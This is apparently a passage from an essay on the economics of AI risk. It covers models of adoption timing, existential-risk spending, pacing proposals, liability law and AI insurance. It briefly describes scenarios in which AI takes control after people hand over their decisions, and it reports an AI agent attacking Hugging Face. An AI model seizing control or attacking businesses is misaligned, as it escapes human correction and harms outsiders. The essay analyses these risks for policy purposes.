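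Aviation has much more precise standards. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite this figure but call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". They recommend that AI companies base decisions mainly on what a model can do and use risk estimates to help set the limits.

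Crash reports and mileage give Waymo's driverless taxis a measured injury rate, but coding agents and companion chatbots have no comparable figure. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, earned far less than the makers of coding agents, yet families have sued it over their children's deaths. This counts against the idea that the most valuable AI is the most dangerous. However, the models that write code can also attack computer networks, and nobody knows how much harm they will do.

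Revenue is easy to count but a poor measure of benefit. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs them $20. The company's revenue is $20 million a month, but the service is worth $50 million to its users. If a competitor forces the price down to $2, revenue falls by 90% while the benefit stays the same. The two values for electricity also differ because people pay much less for it than they would lose without it.

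Revenue also doesn't measure effects on people who aren't customers. When a volunteer uses AI to repair a flaw in free software, everyone who uses that software becomes safer, but the AI company earns at most the price of a subscription. It earns the same amount if the subscriber is a criminal looking for flaws to exploit.

These errors could distort a comparison between value and danger. An open-weight model may be worth a great deal to the people who download it while earning its developer almost nothing. It may also be more dangerous than a similar closed model, because the developer cannot withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. Ranked by revenue, it would appear to be a dangerous technology of little value, which could hide a real tendency for valuable AI to be dangerous. It would be better to ask people what they would give up to keep each product, as OpenAI asked its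 researchers about coding agents, and to compare the answers with the harm to users and outsiders.

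## Economic models in which damage grows with productivity

Society has already rejected many of the worst technologies, so we can't judge from the ones it kept whether useful technologies are dangerous by nature. Some economists instead assume that usefulness and danger are connected and work out what follows. In some of their models a more productive AI also does more damage, and in others growth and danger come from the same use of AI. Economists can use these models to find which conclusions depend on the assumption, but not to establish that it is true.

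### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Each sector uses either an old technology of quality Q_O, which produces Q_O a year, or a new one of quality Q_N, which produces αQ_N a year, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. Quality grows at rate g_O for the old technology and at a faster rate, g_N, for the new one.

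A "disaster" in this model is the arrival of seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. It happens at some point with probability μ, and if it is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. From then on, each sector i that uses the new technology causes damage of δ_i·Q_N a year. This is the assumed link between value and damage, since doubling the technology's quality also doubles the damage. Sectors then want to go back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

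Society learns about the danger only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ at 20% and λ at 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

If damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, a sector should use the new technology before any disaster when

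αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year from the new technology. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives and the sector can't go back. The brackets contain the resulting loss in present value. The first term is the old technology's future output, which the sector gives up, and the second is all future damage beyond what the new technology produces. At a discount rate of ρ, a yearly amount that starts at 1 and grows at rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) today.

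A sector that waits a year loses only that year's gain, because it can still adopt the technology later, but a sector that gets stuck with a harmful technology bears the damage forever. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead grows, so the condition is met in one sector after another, starting with the least dangerous, and the best path is therefore gradual. If every sector could always go back to the old technology, η would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology produced more.

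### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman compare two new technologies, one improving by 2.6% a year and the other by 3.8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and half of all sectors cannot switch back to it after a disaster. The discount rate is 4%, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Putting these numbers into the condition gives the following shares of sectors that should use the new technology.

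| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier because it soon outperforms the old one. But after about 22 years its adoption falls behind that of the slower technology, and it takes 59 years to reach every sector, compared with 43 for the slower one.

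A sector whose damage would be three times its output would have a net loss of twice its output every year if it got stuck. With slow growth, that loss is worth 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 years of current output. With fast growth, it is worth 2/(0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000 years. In year 40, the slower technology would bring this sector a gain of 21% of a year's output and an expected loss of 15%, so the sector should adopt it. The faster technology would bring a gain of 51% and an expected loss of 84%, so the sector should wait.

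The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which is only just above the faster growth rate and so gives distant damage a lot of weight. At a discount rate of 5%, the faster technology would reach every sector first, after about 32 years instead of 36. The effect would still exist in principle, but with these numbers it would come too late to matter.

### If damage doesn't grow with productivity

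In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman replace the proportional damage with a fixed amount for each sector. As the technology improves, its output eventually exceeds this fixed damage by enough that the sector would choose it even after a disaster. Getting stuck is then a temporary problem, and faster growth makes it shorter. Their original numbers, with the 4% discount rate, give these times until every sector should use the new technology:

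| Type of damage | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to quality | 43 years | 59 years |
| Fixed | 21 years | 10 years |

The surprising result therefore reverses if damage does not rise with the technology's value. It also reverses if damage is proportional to the technology's output but smaller than it, because faster growth then increases the output left after the damage. The case for gradual adoption holds under both changes. It also holds under some uncertainty about how bad the damage would be, because any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

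In the main model, where sectors differ in how much damage they cause, adoption starts slowly and later speeds up. If sectors differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption that damage is proportional to productivity by arguing that an AI that writes better will also write better disinformation. Their model is more convincing for misuse than for accidents. General progress in coding made Claude Mythos Preview better at both repairing and attacking software, but a driverless taxi that drives better has fewer crashes.

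### One tax or rules for each sector

Firms adopt too early in this model because part of the damage falls on other people. A firm decides when to adopt using the same condition as society would, but it counts only the damage it bears itself, γ_i, instead of the total damage, δ_i, so its share of the harm is γ_i/δ_i. In one example, a firm in a sector with total damage of 4 bears 2, or half, and firms in more dangerous sectors bear a smaller share. All firms then adopt within about 31 years if growth is slow and 40 if it is fast, instead of the socially optimal 43 and 59.

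A government could correct this with a separate tax on the use of the technology in each sector:

τ_i = μλη(δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

This charges each firm for the expected damage to others. But the government would need to know the damage in every sector, which is hard to do before any disaster has happened.

A single general tax needs less information than separate taxes for each sector, but it can only delay adoption and can't change which firms adopt first. Suppose a social media company would cause damage of 5 and bear only 1 of it, while a hospital would cause damage of 2 and bear all of it. The company will want to adopt the technology before the hospital does, although society would prefer the reverse. Any tax high enough to stop the company also stops the hospital. A general tax can produce the best outcome only if firms in more dangerous sectors always bear more damage themselves.

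Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" for such cases, in which the government bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the others use it. They prove that, if every firm bears less than the full damage, some sandbox is better than no regulation, and a sandbox combined with a general tax can do better than either alone. The problem with the order of adoption doesn't depend on damage growing with productivity, though the size of the best tax does.

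### When to stop using a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a more extreme danger. Each year of using a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by g but also has a probability r of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to keep using it.

If u(c) is the happiness a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the happiness from a little more consumption, then the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

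v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c)

One more year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of r·v(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens at a consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/r

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, g/r is 10, and society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, g/r is 5, which is already below v, so society should never start using AI.

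How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, here θ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if θ is 1, by three quarters if θ is 2, and by seven eighths if θ is 3. These are Jones's results with a yearly risk of 1%:

| θ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
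|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Under Jones's rule, a one-in-three chance of human extinction is acceptable in return for great wealth if θ = 1. At θ = 2, happiness has an upper limit however much people consume, so the same wealth is worth much less.

The rule also implies that rich and poor people will disagree about whether to use the AI. If θ is 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption relative to the American average. Someone with half the average has a v of 2.5 and would want to use the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse it even at 1%.

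Society has to stop only because Jones assumes that growth and risk have the same source. If it could have the growth without the risk, it would never stop. Jones also says in the text that the AI most likely to make people much richer is the most likely to endanger them, but his equations don't include this. If doubling g also doubled r, the ratio g/r would stay the same, and society would stop at the same level of consumption, in half the time and with the same total risk. Faster growth would then be no reason for more caution in Jones's model, unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's.

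### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. If θ is 2, the welfare of society is proportional to

W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, which gives a W of 325.

| If AI succeeds | W | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
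|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%, because happiness is already fairly close to its limit. Halving the death rate justifies a far larger risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

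I doubt that many people would accept a 29% risk of extinction on these grounds. Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people disagree. The calculation also holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population, which it counts as a benefit. If society discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones gets a similar result without endless population growth. With a fixed number of births a year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

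The medical gains also have to be impossible without the dangerous AI. If safer, specialised systems could deliver most of them, people could live longer without taking that risk.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the AI despite the risk and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

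In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care only about themselves. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

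These figures seem too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000, and in Jones's example it reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare the cost of one year of spending with the benefit of all ten. If the cost includes all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero. It rises to about 8% of GDP if the risk is 5%, which is about the median answer AI researchers gave to one version of a survey question that Jones cites.

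In January 2026 Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount to spend on reducing the risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his modelling suggests at least 1% of GDP. Over ten years, 1% would cost about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Jones's main example assumes about a third of that reduction, but safety research may well be cheaper and more effective than it assumes. Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. The estimate doesn't depend on a link between economic value and damage, because the model takes both income and the initial risk as given.

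In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion for AI that can do all human work. They compare a future in which such an AI serves people well with several in which it takes control and humanity dies out, immediately or later. With a realistic θ, they find that society should pay a great deal to prevent extinction, even if its probability is low. If nobody can eliminate the risk, society may be better off not building the AI. As in Jones's model, this last result can reverse if happiness from consumption has no upper limit, but even then society should pay a lot for safety.

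Growiec and Prettner also explain why value and danger might go together. Human decisions are slow, so companies that hand more of them to AI will outcompete those that don't, and the economy grows fastest when AI makes nearly all of them. But people who have handed over their decisions can no longer correct an AI with the wrong goals. If this is right, growth and danger both come from giving up control. The case for avoiding such an AI then depends on this link, because a society that could have the growth while keeping control would not need to choose between them.

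### If people learn about harm by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that some harms appear only when the technology is used, so slower adoption also slows learning.

His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit of b per unit of use and, with probability μ, also does damage of d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Full use therefore reveals the truth, and if society can go back, it drops a harmful AI in the second period. Using AI everywhere is worthwhile when

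b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

where β is the weight on the second period. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. Without any learning, society should use AI only if μ is below 25%. With learning, it should do so if μ is below about 39%. At a μ of 30%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, but what society learns is worth 0.63 in the second.

If society can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn from early use can either lower or raise the best initial level of adoption. At a μ of 20%, society would adopt AI everywhere if it could learn nothing, but the chance to learn makes it best to start with 69% of the economy. At a μ of 26%, society would avoid AI altogether if it could learn nothing, but with learning it should start with 47% of the economy. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone using the product.

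| How society learns | If it can go back | If it can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile, possibly faster if it doesn't |
| In the lab | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

None of this requires damage to grow with productivity, since b and d are fixed. But Gans assumes that learning is proportional to use, so trying AI in 1% of the economy gives only a 1% chance of discovering the harm. A company with as many users as OpenAI can discover even a rare harm by testing on a small fraction of them, and releasing the product to everyone would then add little information. The argument is stronger for harms that depend on widespread use, such as the effect of AI on schools. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would survive to use what was learned.

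### Waiting periods in practice

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

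In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

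With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, 90 days of waiting alone would lower the estimated probability that a disaster is coming only from 20% to 19.8%. If researchers spent those 90 days on tests that had a 50% chance of revealing a real danger, and found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 11%. The plan therefore depends much more on the quality of the testing than on the exact number of days.

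By a rough calculation from Jones's model, a 90-day delay in AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation assumes that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, so the delay would cost about 2.5% of consumption, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With a coding error corrected in August 2025, an online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also finds that a pause is best in some cases.

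Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its decision doesn't bind other companies.

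The economic models assume that one planner decides for the whole economy, so they leave out what happens when a company waits alone. If one company waits six weeks and its competitors don't, it bears most of the loss from the delay, while society gains only a few extra days to prepare. The company may still use the six weeks to make its own model safer, but giving society more time would require its competitors to wait as well.

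## How liability and insurance turn danger into a cost

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes because of a fault in its software. Knight had to pay for its mistaken trades, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent such errors without anyone suing it.

The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that, after a change in 2005, could no longer stop once an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that activated the old function. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened,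 the signal activated the old function on that server, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

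Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades by volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some people got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so part of Knight's loss was somebody else's gain. Knight's collapse could have done more damage, because the firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Even without any law, a trading firm pays for its own bad trades, but it doesn't pay for the disruption it causes to the market.

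The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 to protect the market by requiring firms to have controls against mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight was careless even though it bore most of the loss. A second technician could have checked the servers at very little cost, and Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The firm evidently didn't recognise the danger, so a larger penalty might not have made it more careful.

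Most of the harm from other dangerous products falls on outsiders. As John Wentworth pointed out, liability law can turn a risk tail into a value tail by making the developer pay for that harm. This raises the share of the harm that the developer bears. The chatbot maker would make its product safer only if its share exceeded 32%. Liability can also work through customers. A hospital that has to pay for its AI note-taker's mistakes will pay more for one that makes fewer.

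### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

A government can instead order companies to take precautions before anything goes wrong. Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares the two approaches. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best amount of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h

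A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

A safety rule works even if nobody sues and the firm has no money. But the regulator in Shavell's model doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

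Suppose three firms could cause $100 million, $400 million and $900 million of harm. Each firm's chance of an accident is 1% divided by the number of millions of dollars it spends on care, so a firm that spends $2 million has a 0.5% chance.

| Policy | Spending on care by the three firms ($ million) | Total cost of care and expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 2, 3 | 12.0 |
| Regulation alone | 2.16 each | 13.0 |
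| Liability alone, victims sue half the time | 0.71, 1.41, 2.12 | 12.7 |
| Liability as above, plus a minimum standard of $1 million | 1, 1.41, 2.12 | 12.6 |
| Liability alone, victims always sue but each firm has only $100 million | 1, 1, 1 | 17.0 |

When victims sue half the time, combining liability with regulation works best, and the minimum standard can be less than half as strict as it would be without lawsuits. The more dangerous firms exceed the minimum because they fear being sued. Shavell proves that combining the two is best whenever firms' incentives are somewhat too weak. If those incentives are very weak, as in the last row, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

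Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and administrative costs. AI developers usually know more about their models than a regulator does, which favours liability, but a danger that developers underestimate and the regulator understands favours regulation. AI can cause both ordinary accidents and serious harm to health or the environment. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules.

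### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose an AI company with $30 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. But the company can lose only $30 million, so its expected loss is $300,000, or 3% of the expected harm. It would refuse to spend $1 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though it would save society $10 million on average. Such a company is judgment-proof, as Character.AI may have been when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

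Another company of the same size causes ten accidents a year, each doing $1 million in harm. Its expected harm is also $10 million a year, but it can pay for all of it. Liability therefore works much better for many small accidents than for a few huge ones. Liability also gives the first company no reason to make a disaster smaller, because it loses $30 million whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion. Its managers may still fear damage to their reputations, or prison if they break the law.

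The largest AI developers can pay far more in damages than smaller companies, but they could also do far more harm. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure US agencies use, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion in harm. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that, and probably much less, because its shares would collapse.

### Harm that courts miss

Victims may also be unable to show who harmed them. Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 patients would die of a disease anyway, and bad advice from a medical chatbot raises the number to 125. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death is 20%, so all 125 families lose in court, and the company pays nothing for the 25 deaths it caused. If the number rose to 300, the chance would be 67%, and the company would have to pay for all 300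 deaths, although it caused only 200.

Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the death. The company would then pay 20% of the damages in each of the 125 cases, which adds up to full damages for 25 deaths. But courts would need a good estimate of how many deaths the chatbot caused.

Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a faulty shopping agent costs ten million people $20 each, the total harm is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine the claims if a court allows it. Higher damages can make up for missing lawsuits. If only one victim in ten sues, and the firm has to pay each one who does ten times their loss, it can expect to pay for all the harm. US courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, as in the Key Largo verdict against Tesla, but generally only for malicious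 or reckless conduct.

### Charging for near misses

No court could award damages after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still do far more harm than a company and its insurers could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes like these. He would therefore make companies pay for the danger earlier, when they cause a smaller, related accident.

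Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company's expected payment also rises by $100 million a year (10% of $1 billion).

Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also recommends strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. Under ordinary US negligence law, they have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and choosing not to build the system doesn't count as one.

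The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than the catastrophe. If the small accident had only a 0.1% chance each year, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that the proposal would work poorly if companies expected few small accidents. A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely.

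The size of the award would also depend on the estimated probability of an event that has never happened. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 140 on the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation. With a similar disagreement in court, the award could be $1 billion under one estimate and about $7 million under the other.

Weil also acknowledges that US courts have never based punitive damages on harm that didn't occur, and thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation. But legislation might not be enough, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation.

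Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies put other people at risk. Shavell's model supports Weil when a company can pay for the harm and knows more than the regulator. It supports van der Merwe and coauthors when the possible harm is many times the company's assets. Punitive damages don't help in that case, because a company can't pay more than it has.

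### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear industry

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. The company with $30 million in assets wouldn't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because a policy covering the full $1 billion would cost at least $10 million a year and save it an expected $300,000.

If the law made the company buy the policy, its incentive to be careful would depend on whether the insurer could check its precautions. An insurer that could might cut the premium by $5 million if the company halved the danger. If the insurer couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones, the premium would stay the same whatever the company did. Compulsory insurance would then make the company less careful, because it would no longer be risking even its own $30 million.

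With a tax equal to the expected harm, the government would not need to collect $1 billion after a disaster. The company could pay $10 million a year, at least for a while, and would pay less if it reduced the danger. But the government would have to estimate that danger in advance.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes insurance compulsory for the US nuclear industry and limits its liability. Each large plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors share the extra cost, up to about $16 billion in total. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress has to decide how to help the victims.

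The shared payment gives every owner a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. Critics object that the limit is a hidden subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents. The Japanese government has estimated that the 2011 Fukushima accident cost roughly $160 billion, and the US scheme would cover only about a tenth of that. Congress accepted the limit because companies wouldn't build reactors without one. Nuclear plants also need a regulator's approval to operate, so their safety record doesn't show what liability could achieve alone.

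### When liability works better than a ban

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability has an advantage when nobody yet knows which of two competing technologies is harmful. In the model, liability does at least as well as a tax on technologies already shown to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as a ban on using them, and a ban on use does better than a ban on further research.

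Suppose technology A does 1.3 units of harm, but research has raised its value to 2, so its net benefit is 0.7. Technology B is worth 1 and has a 40% chance of doing the same harm, so its expected net benefit is 0.48. Society should use A. But the tax applies only to A, because nobody has shown that B is harmful. Firms therefore value B at 1 and choose it. A ban on A would also lead firms to choose B.

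Under liability, firms also consider the harm that B might do. Even if a firm can pay no more than the 1 unit it gains from B, its expected payment is 0.4. B is then worth 0.6 to the firm, so it chooses A.

This ranking applies to moderate harm. Gans mostly assumes that the harm is small enough for an improved version of a harmful technology to be worth using, and says the case for bans is stronger when the harm is larger. In the example with $30 million in assets, the harm is more than 30 times what the company can pay, so the model offers little support for relying on lawsuits.

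### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union is about to make it easier to sue AI companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

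Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Claims can include medically recognised psychological injury, which could matter for companion chatbots. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

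The directive compensates individuals, not companies, and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In most member states, manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defence reduces their incentive to look for new kinds of danger. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence.

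In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on someone's fault rather than on a defective product. The directive would have made it easier to prove that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In the United States, AI liability depends mainly on general state law on negligence and defective products. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed in 2025, but other courts may not treat chatbots as products. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously.

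Members of Congress disagree about whether AI developers should face more liability or less. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if they publish certain information about their models.

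Protecting firms from lawsuits can make sense when courts often make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that firms meeting a safety standard should face smaller penalties or sometimes none. But the standard has to reduce the danger. Publishing information about a model doesn't make that model safer, though it may help doctors choose a safer one.

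### What insurers will cover

An insurer has to price a danger to cover it, so the insurance market gives some evidence of whether anyone can price AI's tail risk. So far, insurers have been willing to cover only a small part of it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, though they have an interest in selling cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of insurance, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

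Businesses that use AI are often insured against AI losses by accident, because their ordinary policies don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies like these. Insurers are starting to exclude that risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published optional exclusions for generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which covers any claim that arises from any use of AI by anyone. Marsh, a broker that represents insurance buyers, calls such exclusions a "backward step" that will lead to more disputes.

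These exclusions give a hospital that loses its cover more reason to demand a reliable product, because it must pay for its AI's mistakes itself. But a small clinic may go bankrupt after one serious mistake, and its patients may then get no compensation.

Insurance may also protect the victims of an AI agent better than it protects the company that runs the agent. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) concludes that a business attacked by an agent, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, may well be able to claim on its own cyber insurance. The company that ran the agent may have no cover, because its policies generally require a wrongful act by the company or a failure that fits the policy's definition. If the victim's insurer pays and nobody sues the developer, the developer bears none of that cost.

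Insurers have good reason to avoid large AI risks even when the expected harm is modest. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital has a 1% chance a year of claiming all of it. If the hospitals' mistakes are independent, claims average $10 million a year and hardly ever exceed $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, claims still average $10 million a year, but they are zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

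Average claims are the same in both cases, but the insurer has to keep $1 billion available instead of $20 million. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for tying up that money, it has to charge $60 million instead of $11 million. A high premium or a refusal to sell cover therefore doesn't prove that an AI product is very dangerous. The insurer may be worried that all the claims will arrive together, or may have too little data to estimate their size.

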